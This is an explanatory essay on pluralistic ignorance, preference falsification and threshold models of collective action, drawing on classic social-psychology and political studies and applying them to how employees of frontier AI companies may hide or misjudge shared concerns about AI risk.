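# Pluralistic ignorance about risk inside AI companies, and ways to bring hidden concerns to light

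## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it differs from ordinary silence

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most of the others do not. In a lecture, for example, hardly anyone may follow the argument, yet nobody asks a question, and each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understand. Katz and Allport, two psychologists at Syracuse University, introduced the term in *Students' Attitudes* in 1931. Researchers have since applied it to student drinking, race relations, authoritarian regimes and public opinion on climate change. Halbesleben and Buckley remarked in *Pluralistic ignorance* in 2004 that management scholars had only recently taken up the concept, which had more than 75 years of research behind it.

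The concept is relevant to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their employees can often see dangers before outsiders can. If many of them are worried but each believes that few colleagues are, they may never raise a concern in the meeting where it could have changed a decision.

### Three numbers in a team of 100

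Three quantities, all measurable in any group, are enough to describe pluralistic ignorance. Private concern is a person's worry about risk, whether or not they voice it. Expressed concern is the worry they voice where colleagues or managers can hear it. The third is a second-order belief, or a belief about what other people think. Here it is each member's estimate of how many colleagues are worried, averaged over the group.

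Suppose a team of 100 people is preparing to release a product. Sixty are worried about it, ten have said so, and the average member guesses that 15 are worried. This is pluralistic ignorance because the average guess is far below the true number. Members guess too low partly because they rely mostly on what the ten have said, but the definition does not depend on how many people have spoken.

This usage follows Miller's (2023) review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, which defines pluralistic ignorance as a difference between the average of group members' actual views and the average of what they think the group's view is. By this definition, only a group can be in pluralistic ignorance. One team member who guesses 15 is just wrong, and if the others' guesses were scattered evenly around 60, their errors would cancel out. The error has to be shared, but it can run in either direction.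 An average guess of 90 would also qualify, and would mean that the team thought itself more anxious than it was. Miller adds that the members are confidently mistaken about their group, rather than unsure.

Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, found no consensus on the definition in the literature and proposed a stricter one, in which everybody acts against their private belief and takes everybody else's behavior at face value. The team of 100 would not meet this definition, because 40 of its members are not worried and ten have spoken up. Almost no real workplace would meet it either. The strict version suits logicians who want to model the phenomenon, but a survey can detect the looser version, which is a difference between averages.

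Still, the meaning of a difference between averages depends on where the averages fall. Many climate policies have the support of two-thirds or more of Americans, and according to *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), 80–90% of Americans underestimate that support, often by 20 percentage points or more. An error of that size makes a two-thirds majority look like a minority. In a study of attitudes to diversity covered by PsyPost, about 82% of participants agreed with statements in favor of diversity, and participants guessed that about 55% of Americans would. That gap is also large, but the participants still believed that they were in the majority, and a person with no idea of the answer might well say "about half". The team's guess of 15 is far too low to come from people guessing "about half", and it leads each of the 60 to think that they belong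 to a small minority.

A private concern is rarely hidden from everyone, since most people tell a spouse or a friend on another team. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, treat a private preference as one that a person reveals in some circles and withholds in others. Katz and Allport had similarly objected to the assumption that what a student tells his roommate is his real opinion and what he tells a professor is pure fiction. Both opinions affect how he behaves. For the team, then, private concern means what members would report if they were sure that the answer could not reach their colleagues or managers. It need not be more real than what they say at work.

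### Other teams that look the same from outside

A new hire hears 10 of the team's 100 members voice a worry. They would hear the same thing on at least four quite different teams.

| State of the team | Privately worried | Have said so | Average guess | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | 60 | 10 | 15 | 50 are worried and silent, 40 are not worried |
| Open secret | 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 are worried and silent, 40 are not worried |
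| Real disagreement | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 are worried and silent, 85 have considered the risk and think it acceptable |
| Indifference | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 are worried and silent, 85 have given it little thought |

The open secret is ordinary silence. Everybody knows that most of the team is worried, but people keep quiet, perhaps because they fear for their jobs or think speaking up would achieve nothing. Telling this team that 60 of its members are worried would change nothing, because they already know it.

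Real disagreement and indifference produce identical numbers, so telling them apart requires asking whether the people who are not worried have formed a view at all. If the 85 have weighed the risk, they may have good reasons that the worried members ought to hear. If they have never considered it, they might change their minds after an hour with the evidence. Neither case involves a hidden majority. Pluralistic ignorance also does not require unanimity. In the original team, 40 people sincerely disagree with the other 60 and would still disagree after everyone learned the true count.

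Preference falsification is harder to place in the table, which records what people think rather than what they do. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term for knowingly expressing a view other than one's own because of social or material pressure, and used the idea to explain why some regimes collapse without warning. Suppose a manager goes around the room before the launch, and 30 of the 50 silent worriers say they are comfortable with it. Those 30 have falsified their preferences, while the other 20, whom the manager never reached, have only stayed silent. Either group could exist in a team that guesses 15, or in one that guesses 60 and knows its members are hiding their views.

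Ross and Wang argue that researchers have blurred this line. In their account, people who falsify their views know that they are presenting different views in different settings, and may feel the strain of it. Pluralistic ignorance doesn't require such duplicity. They cite research on women in rural China who thought of divorce as rare and exotic until they moved to a city, found that it was much more common, and began to consider leaving unhappy marriages. The women were wrong about what was normal, but they need not have misstated their own opinion of divorce. Ross and Wang also suggest that people in this position may have no settled opinion on the norm until somebody asks. If that is right, the border between pluralistic ignorance and indifference is less sharp than the table suggests, and some of the 60 might hold a vague unease that became a "worry" only when they read the word in a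 survey.

The false consensus effect is the tendency to assume that other people share one's own view. Miller explains why it is not the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, despite sounding like it. False consensus means that people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who don't, while pluralistic ignorance means that the group's average estimate differs from the view's actual popularity. Suppose the 60 worried members guess, on average, that 70 members are worried, and the 40 unworried members guess 45. The team's average guess is 60, which is correct, so there is false consensus but no pluralistic ignorance. If the worried members instead guess 19 and the unworried members 9, the worried still give the higher figure, but the average is 15, so the team shows both effects.

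### The students of Syracuse and the whites who misjudged one another

The work that named the concept already contained most of these complications. In 1926 Syracuse University set aside two hours to give all its students a long anonymous questionnaire, part of which asked what kinds of people they would exclude from their fraternities and rooming houses. Much of the resulting book came from Daniel Katz's doctoral dissertation.

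Katz and Allport report that no more than 5% of students were willing to admit Black people to close social relationships. Students often explained such exclusions by pointing to public opinion and their fraternity's reputation, but Katz and Allport suspected that they were partly rationalizing their own prejudice. They also believed that the students shared an error. In a passage that Psychology Fanatic's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reproduces, they wrote of an "inaccurate estimate of the 'group opinion'" that everyone in the fraternity accepted. Later writers usually present the result as a paradox. Miller recounts that most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out because they believed that the other members objected.

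The two accounts can both be true, since a student may have no objection of his own and still vote to exclude for the sake of the house's reputation. But the doubt that Katz and Allport raised remains, because "I wouldn't mind, but the others would" is both what a person in pluralistic ignorance would say and a convenient excuse. The same is true of an employee who says "I'd support a delay, but nobody else here would." Telling the two apart requires measuring the whole group's private views separately from its members' guesses about one another. The Syracuse questionnaire made this at least partly possible because it covered everyone.

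The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman strengthened the case for the concept in 1975, when he found that white Americans overestimated one another's support for racial segregation. According to Miller, many whites had privately abandoned segregation, did not realize that others had too, and so went along with arrangements they no longer favored. Whites who favored segregation and whites who opposed it both overestimated how many others supported it. This error is hard to explain as an excuse for going along, because the segregationists had nothing to excuse. It is harder to establish whether the error slowed desegregation, since people who misjudged their neighbors may have gone along for other reasons. Miller concedes that studies of pluralistic ignorance do not always test the effects on behavior that they attribute to it.

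### Knowing, and knowing that others know

If someone polls the team of 100 anonymously and finds the true figure of 60, what happens next depends on who learns the result and how.

If only the managers see it, the members will keep guessing 15, and only the managers will know that much of the team's silence may be based on a mistake.

If each member instead reads the result in a private message that mentions no other recipients, the average guess should rise to about 60, provided people believe the poll. The pluralistic ignorance is then over by the definition above, but the silence may continue. Suppose a worried member has a threshold of 20, meaning she would speak up if 20 others did. She now knows that 60 colleagues are worried, but as far as she can tell, they still think only 15 are. She expects them to keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Dozens of people can reason this way at once,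 each unaware that the others have also seen the result.

An announcement to the whole team in one room removes that obstacle. Every member hears the figure and sees the others hear it, so it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The member with a threshold of 20 now has some reason to expect others to join her, though she may still fear her manager or think the effort pointless.

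Some early researchers thought public opinion polls could correct pluralistic ignorance across a whole country. *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*, written by Allport in 1940, listed this among the functions of polls. A favorite example was the American ban on alcohol. Katz and a colleague, quoted by Miller, claimed in 1938 that supporters of the ban had tried to suppress straw polls, and that prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon" once an objective count appeared. This is weak evidence, because the account includes no measurement of what Americans thought other Americans believed before the polls came out.

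### Three worries that people at AI companies may hold

So far it has not mattered what the 60 people in the example are worried about. At a frontier AI company it matters a good deal, because "worried" covers at least three things.

An employee may worry about a fault in a product, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a coding agent that deletes files it should have left alone. Another may worry about the company's safety practices, such as whether it tests models for long enough before release or guards them well enough against theft. A third may doubt that anyone should build such systems at all, even if a model has no known faults and the company's tests are exemplary. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI development could outrun human control. Their fear is close to this last doubt, although they asked for the means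 to slow down and not for an end to the work.

One person can hold all three worries or only one, and a team can correctly judge how common one worry is among its members while misjudging another. Suppose that of the 60 worried members, 50 are worried about a product fault, 25 about safety practice and 12 about building the system at all, with some people counted more than once. If the average member guesses that 15 colleagues think the company should not be building the system, that guess is nearly right. Comparing it with the 60 who are "worried about risk" would produce a gap of 45, but only because the comparison is between different worries. To show pluralistic ignorance at an AI company, researchers therefore have to ask people about their own view and their colleagues' views of the same worry, in the same words.

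## How people come to misjudge what their peers think

In the team of 100, the average member guesses that 15 colleagues are worried when 60 are. Members could be this far off either because they hear mostly from unrepresentative colleagues or because they see a fair cross-section of the team and misread it.

People in a large group notice its loudest members most, so they can misjudge the group when those members are unrepresentative. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* collects cases of this. Prison guards and inmates each overestimated their own side's hostility to the other, and Klofas and Toch found in 1982 that the hardliners in both camps tended to regard themselves as spokesmen. In 1972, students at Vassar College, a liberal campus, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because a very liberal minority did much of the talking. In a vegetarian dormitory, a researcher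 traced part of the residents' mistaken belief in strict eating rules to one conspicuous "vegan fascist".

Sampling cannot explain the silent lecture hall, though, where every student can see all the others. There the error has to come from misreading.

### Misreading people in plain view

The misjudgment starts when people look calmer than they feel. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied bystanders in emergencies, observed that nobody in a crowd wants to raise a false alarm, so each person keeps up "an unruffled front" while deciding what to do. An employee who is undecided about a risk may likewise look relaxed in a meeting.

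Her colleagues then assume she is as calm as she looks, even though they are feigning calm themselves and have good reason to suspect that she is too. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* offers two explanations for this mistake.

One cause is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can see what they feel. An employee who feels alarmed can't see her own face and assumes that she looks alarmed. When her colleagues look calm, she concludes that they are. The illusion also affects people who are trying to drop a hint. Managers, for example, overestimate how clearly they have delivered negative feedback, but not praise. Ten engineers could each leave a meeting believing they had raised a concern, when none of them had noticed anyone else raising one.

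The other explanation applies even if the employee knows that she looks as calm as everyone else. She knows that embarrassment kept her quiet, but she cannot feel her colleagues' embarrassment, so she assumes they are quiet because nothing is bothering them. Shelton and Richeson found the same pattern in 2005 among Black and white students who wanted more contact with each other. Both groups attributed their own reserve to fear of rejection and the other group's to lack of interest. A video of the meeting might correct the illusion of transparency, but it would not correct this second error, because the employee already knows how she looks.

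Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested the embarrassment explanation in 1987. They gave students a deliberately confusing text to read in small groups and told them they could ask the experimenter for help. Participants who admitted they had not asked for fear of embarrassment thought the others had not asked because they were not confused. This is good evidence for the mechanism among strangers who spend an hour together. Colleagues of several years have more chances to learn what the others think, and a laboratory study cannot measure how much difference that makes.

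More contact with colleagues may not help, however. If a loud minority persuades the worried members of a team that they are alone, those members start to act unworried and so mislead one another. A new hire who meets 50 colleagues instead of five will reduce her sampling error, but if most of the 50 are hiding their worry, she will only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Drinking at Princeton

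Deborah Prentice and Miller tested the idea outside the laboratory in four studies of drinking at Princeton University, published in 1993. In the first, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable the average student was. They put themselves at 5.33 on average and the average student at 7.04. According to Boing Boing (2014), Prentice and Miller suspected that students saw their friends drinking too much at parties and assumed that they were enjoying it. Students also underestimated how much their peers differed from one another. Schroeder and Prentice wrote in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998) that most students believed their peers were "uniformly more comfortable" with campus drinking than they were.

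The second study added a question about friends, and students thought that even their friends were more at ease with the drinking than they were themselves.

For the third, the researchers interviewed 50 second-year students in September and again in December. Over the term, the men's attitudes toward drinking moved closer to what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. If this is right, pluralistic ignorance can end without anybody learning the truth, because people come to hold the view they mistakenly attributed to their peers. Members of a team who hide their worries for long enough may likewise come to worry less. But only half of the 50 students were men, and a term of parties might have made them more comfortable with drinking regardless of what they believed about their peers.

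The fourth study concerned a new university ban on beer kegs. Students tended to think their peers objected to the ban more than they themselves did. Those who felt out of step with the average student were less willing to collect signatures or give up time to protest, which could simply be because they minded the ban less. They also expected to attend fewer reunions after graduating. Mild views about kegs aren't an obvious reason to skip reunions, so this looks more like an effect of feeling deviant. But it is only a correlation, and students who already felt detached from Princeton may have been quicker to assume they differed from everyone else.

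Later surveys found similar gaps elsewhere, and many colleges have run campaigns to correct them. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities. The share who overestimated how much their peers drank sometimes passed 70%, and in some cases they were off by three drinks or more. One of the researchers blamed the few most visible drinkers, which is the sampling explanation again. Both errors produce the same gap in a survey, so the drinking studies cannot show how much each contributes.

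### The possibility that nobody is mistaken

In these surveys, students may have misreported their own views rather than misjudged their peers' views. Suppose the average Princeton student's true comfort level was 7. Students might have reported 5.33 to avoid sounding enthusiastic about drunkenness to a psychologist, and then guessed correctly that their peers were at about 7. That would produce the same gap without any misjudgment. Lisa Wade, a sociologist, gave the same two explanations in a comment on student drug and alcohol use, writing that either the self-reports are too low or the students are wrong about one another.

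In a survey at an AI company, an engineer who wants to seem responsible might overstate her worry about risk, and one who suspects that her manager will see the answers might understate it. Paying people for accurate guesses about their colleagues' views does not make their answers about themselves more honest.

The surest remedy for unreliable self-reports is to establish the truth some other way. Miller and McFarland chose a text they knew was confusing, so participants who thought the others had understood it were wrong, regardless of what anyone said about their own understanding. Breath tests could serve the same purpose in a study of drinking, but there is no equivalent test for how worried an engineer is.

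For attitudes, the best available designs make it impossible to link an answer to a person. In a list experiment, people report only how many items on a list apply to them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used one in Saudi Arabia to check whether men were honest about supporting women's work outside the home. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) cites that study and one of Hong Kong students as examples where people shading their answers was not a primary concern. But shading did matter in research on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, so researchers need to check for it on each topic.

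The Princeton studies had no such check. The third one is some evidence against the objection, since anyone raising it would have to explain why men stopped understating their comfort between September and December while women continued to do so. Still, the 1.7-point gap could be partly misperception and partly politeness, and it isn't possible to separate the two using the published averages.

### How common the errors are

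Findings about campus drinking might not apply to other topics. Bursztyn and Yang collected 81 papers in which people outside the laboratory gave their perceptions of other people's opinions, beliefs, characteristics or behavior. The papers cover 434 such perceptions, on subjects from immigration to tax evasion, and contain more than a million observations.

A guess counted as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth, a fairly generous margin. Only 20% of the perceptions had a majority of respondents guessing correctly, and more than 30% had over three-quarters guessing wrong.

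The errors also lean to one side. Only around a tenth of the cases had about as many overestimates as underestimates, as random guessing would produce. In almost half, errors in one direction outnumbered errors in the other by more than 2.5 to 1. For the share of immigrants in the population, the ratio of overestimates to underestimates was about 3 to 1 in Europe and more than 11 to 1 in the United States. Respondents were no more accurate when the truth was near the middle of the scale, so the errors don't come simply from people saying "about half" when they have no idea.

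Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error in one direction, but the review does not show that hidden opinions cause most of these errors. Stereotypes and slanted media would produce the same pattern, and some of the errors are about facts that people would not be embarrassed to reveal, such as the number of immigrants in a country. Bursztyn and Yang say that most of the studies cannot distinguish between these causes. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish a study when it finds a misperception, so misperceptions are probably less common than the review implies.

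The most relevant result for a company is that people judged members of their own group much better than they judged outsiders. Democrats, for instance, were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Colleagues should therefore judge each other's views better than strangers would. But the comparison comes from only eight papers, five of which cover Democrats and Republicans. The Princeton students also misjudged their peers even though they were guessing about their own group.

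### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment published in 1968, Latané and Darley observed people's behavior instead of giving them questionnaires about their attitudes. They left students to fill in forms in a small room and, after a few minutes, began pumping in white smoke through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%).

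That last figure is much lower than it looks, because any one of three people could have reported the smoke. If each had done so 75% of the time, independently of the others, 98% of the groups would have produced at least one report. At 50% per person, seven groups in eight would have. Eight groups is a very small sample, but a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They may have been saving face. If they meant it, they were not hiding their alarm by the end, because seeing the others stay calm had convinced them there was no fire, much as the imagined norm seems to have changed the men at Princeton. Latané and Darley leaned toward this reading, although many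 writers treat the result as a clear case of pluralistic ignorance, in which three frightened people fool one another by looking calm.

Some of the delay also came before anyone had noticed the smoke, when there was no reaction yet to hide. People alone typically noticed it in under five seconds, while the first person to notice in a group typically took about 20. Latané and Darley thought that people in groups kept their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare.

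Another of their experiments shows that groups can fail to act even when nobody misreads anyone's face. Each participant heard someone having what sounded like a seizure in another room. Those who believed that four other people could also hear it were less likely to help, and slower to do so, even though they could not see the others. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* gives the usual explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will step in. An employee could know that all her colleagues share her worry and still leave it to one of them to report it.

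### Whether AI needs a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He wrote that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm. He inferred that they hesitate because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

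Yudkowsky argued that people were waiting for a similar signal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and that it would never come. Experts can always explain a milestone away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, this partly showed that chess was easier to automate than people had thought. Even the builders of a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later. For readers who felt too uncertain to act, Yudkowsky proposed a test in which they imagine being just as uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but in a world where everyone shares that uncertainty and agrees on what to do. If acting feels much easier in that world, uncertainty about AGI was not what was stopping them.

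The test is clever, but it changes two things at once. In the imagined world everyone also agrees on the right policy, which a sensible person might take as evidence that the policy is good.

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence that experts adjust the views they express is weaker. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, those asked when machines could do every occupation forecast 121 years, while those asked a similar question about every task forecast 44 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people were giving socially desirable answers. But commenters on his essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for individual occupations, and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

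Katja Grace, who has helped run large surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021). She doubted that alarms work as Yudkowsky described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in their seats even when an alarm sounded. She thought that when alarms do empty a building, it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise or carry the authority of whoever runs the place. But the rerun is a poor test of Yudkowsky's theory, because actors who sit through an alarm give the participant good reason to think that leaving is still not acceptable. Testing whether an alarm makes a group feel free to leave would require a group made up entirely of real participants.

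Grace's more important claim was that concern usually spreads without any alarm. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes, a third goes to look, and the group gradually becomes more worried or less. She pointed out that scientists became concerned about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA this way, starting with a few people who were willing to look silly. But the process can stall, as one of her stories shows. She and some colleagues were in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and quietly looked it up on her phone.

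She also questioned whether fear is the emotion that people are ashamed of. She suggested that it would be just as awkward to walk out of the room because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She calls people who are inhibited by an audience "groupstruck". If she is right, making it respectable to fear AI would not be enough, because an employee might still dread interrupting the meeting.

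Events since then have given both Yudkowsky and Grace some support. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the abilities once proposed as signs that AGI was near. AI systems have now achieved all of them, and, as Yudkowsky predicted, none produced general agreement that AGI was near. But he also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep ridiculing the worry until shortly before AGI arrived. Instead, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and many employees of frontier companies later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. No single event made it acceptable to voice this worry, which fits Grace's account better. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, so he could reply that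 AGI is now close. Grace never claimed that gradually growing concern would come fast enough.

To speed it up, she suggested that people discuss a risk in pairs before they discuss it as a group, because raising a doubt with one person is easier than raising it with a room. She guessed that participants in the smoke experiment would leave sooner if they could message a partner, which would be easy to test.

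## How people hide their views under pressure, and why this can end suddenly

The students in the smoke-filled room risked little more than embarrassment by speaking up. Criticizing a dictatorship or an employer can have far worse consequences, and some people lie about their views instead of merely looking calm. Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification is about such lies and why revolutions that look inevitable afterward surprise almost everyone at the time. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) recounts that a CIA study in September 1977 found Iran to be an island of stability. The Shah fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

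### The cost of saying what one thinks

In Kuran's model, a person deciding whether to support a government in public considers reputation (how other people will reward or punish them for their stance) and integrity (how much it bothers them to lie). They choose the stance that gives them the larger sum of the two. Kuran leaves out how much better their life would be if the government fell, because in a country of millions, one person's stance has almost no effect on whether it falls.

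The reputational benefit of joining a side grows with its size, because a large movement can do more for its supporters than a small one. Suppose siding with the government is worth 10 points when everyone supports it and falls steadily to zero as people leave, while siding with the opposition rises from zero to 10 points. If S is the opposition's share of the public, a woman who hates the government and would give up 6 points to avoid lying about it joins the opposition when 10S + 6 is greater than 10(1 − S), so her threshold is 20%. A neighbor who dislikes the government only mildly, and would give up 2 points, waits for 40%. A sincere supporter of the government, who would have to lie to join the opposition and would give up 6 points to avoid it, holds out until 80%. Kuran uses this to explain why some of the Shah's supporters stood by him at great risk even after he had lost power.

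People's thresholds can change even when their private views don't. If the government becomes more lenient and loyalty is then worth at most 6 points, the woman will act as soon as anyone else does, and her neighbor's threshold will fall from 40% to 25%.

Conversely, people can come to hate a government without any of them saying so. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." In one of his worked examples, a fifth of the population completely opposes the government, yet everyone supports it in public. If people came to believe that the opposition had more than 15% support, it would grow until everyone supported it. If they believed it had less, it would shrink to nothing. Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations partly to make people expect wider opposition, and spread the message that even the Shah's soldiers sympathized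 with the crowds.

Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift in public support minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. Here that is 100% minus 15%, or 0.85. Another society could look identical before any shift but have a potential of only 0.3, because the opposition must appear to have 50% support before the shift starts, and its support would then settle at 80%.

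### A riot that depends on one person

Kuran built on an idea from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which imagines 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

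If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The crowd's average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

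In general, if a share r of the group is acting now, the share acting at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below r. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, which is less contrived than having one person at every threshold. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

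An outside observer is therefore unlikely to forecast the outcome correctly. A poll might measure the average threshold to within a few points, but a difference of 0.01 can decide the outcome. The result also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large city with the same even spread of thresholds, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain one starter whom nobody follows. More than half the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the whole city would riot if it gathered in one place. When Granovetter's colleague simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to their friends, the original crowd of 100 also usually produced only one rioter.

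The crowd in this model stalls even though nobody is mistaken about anyone else and people can see exactly how many others are rioting. The same could happen in the open-secret team from earlier, where everyone knows that 60 of the 100 members are worried. If ten members have spoken and the least cautious silent member is waiting for 15, nobody else will speak. The model also assumes that people become bolder as others join, but an experiment with Hong Kong students found that some stayed home from a protest after learning that more people than they expected planned to go.

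### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

The best-studied case of a sudden change is East Germany in 1989. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts that 500,000 people revolted there in June 1953. The regime crushed the revolt, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. Then the people of Leipzig marched on 13 consecutive Mondays, starting on September 25, 1989.

The first march followed the weekly prayers for peace at St. Nicholas' Church. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*, police blocked the roads to the market, so the crowd turned the other way onto the city's ring road. About 5,000 people walked along it, and the surprised police did not intervene. Anyone watching learned that thousands of people were willing to march and that, this time at least, they could do so without being stopped.

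Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989* records that up to 20,000 people came the following Monday, and that this time the security forces tried to block their path. The fourfold increase in a week showed that the first crowd was not made up only of the city's few committed dissidents.

The march on October 9 was the most frightening. Communist governments had always suppressed comparable protests with violence, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*, and the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing only four months earlier. Tens of thousands marched anyway, and the government did not try to crack down. People who had stayed home out of fear now had much less reason to be afraid.

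Turnout peaked on November 6. Lohmann puts it at more than 300,000, while The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall* gives as many as half a million, which would be close to Leipzig's entire population. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

Kuran explained the East European revolutions of 1989 in his 1991 article *Now out of Never*. By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of a successful uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow explosively.

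Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, gave a slightly different account in her 1994 article *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*. In Kuran's theory, people learn from a large march how many others are willing to oppose the regime. Lohmann added that they also learn how bad the regime is, because each marcher has some private experience of it and would not take the risk without a reason. Similarly, if 60 members of a team turn out to be worried about a product, their colleagues learn that worry is common and get some evidence that the product is dangerous.

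How much a march reveals depends on how turnout compares with expectations and on who marches. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) explains that in Lohmann's theory, moderates learn almost nothing from extremists, who would have protested anyway, and far more from people like themselves. The same reasoning would apply to the statements AI company staff signed in 2026, where a known critic's signature would reveal less than that of a colleague nobody had thought was worried.

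Lohmann counted 42 Monday marches in five cycles, the last in 1991, and argued that they died out because they had less and less left to reveal. This is weak support for the theory, because the marchers had also won open borders, free elections and German unification by then, so they had less to march for.

### Enforcing a norm that nobody wants

Fear of punishment explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but it is less clear why they would punish others for breaking it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) proposes that people who comply insincerely worry that others can tell, so they attack dissenters to appear sincere. An engineer who is worried about a launch but has told her manager she is comfortable with it might therefore call a colleague's objection alarmist.

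To see whether this could spread through a group, they simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each of whom could see only eight neighbors. Five were true believers who would always follow the norm. The other 995 privately opposed it, with convictions ranging in strength from 0 to 0.38.

Suppose that three of a skeptic's eight neighbors are believers who pressure him to comply. The pressure on him is 3/8, or 0.375, and he complies if that exceeds the strength of his conviction. Enforcing the norm takes an extra 0.125 of pressure, so he also starts pressuring others if his conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of the skeptics. This adds to the pressure on his neighbors. If the five believers live close together, the process continues until nearly everyone is enforcing a norm that 99.5% of them oppose. The believers can then stop enforcing it because the skeptics do.

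This did not happen when the believers were scattered at random or when everyone could see everyone else, because the skeptics could then tell how few believers there were. Replacing more than a tenth of the ties between neighbors with ties to random strangers also prevented it. By this reasoning, a company should worry about close-knit teams whose members rarely talk to outsiders. But real friends may tell each other things that simulated neighbors do not. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that a study of five vegetarian communities found the opposite. Close friendships there made people better informed about the norm because they confessed their lapses to friends.

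When skeptics in the simulation could gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing, enforcement unexpectedly collapsed. New converts had nothing to hide, so they stopped pressuring others, which left the remaining skeptics under less pressure. Two-thirds of the population ended up ignoring the norm. Similarly, the men at Princeton whose views drifted toward the drinking norm might have put less pressure on students who didn't drink, though no one has shown that this happened.

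A simulation can show only that such a spiral is possible. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested the behavior behind it with real people. They gave each of 52 students three cups of nonalcoholic wine to rate. Cups A and B held the same wine, and C held that wine with vinegar added. Before rating them, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, whom the computer had invented. All four praised A and rated B very poorly, some of them below C. Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 conformed by rating B below A. Another invented taster then gave A and B the same high rating.

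Finally, the students graded one another's skill as tasters, either in private or in front of the group. In private, students who had gone along with the majority gave the dissenter higher grades than the four who had misled them, but in public they gave the dissenter lower grades. Students who had not gone along favored the dissenter either way.

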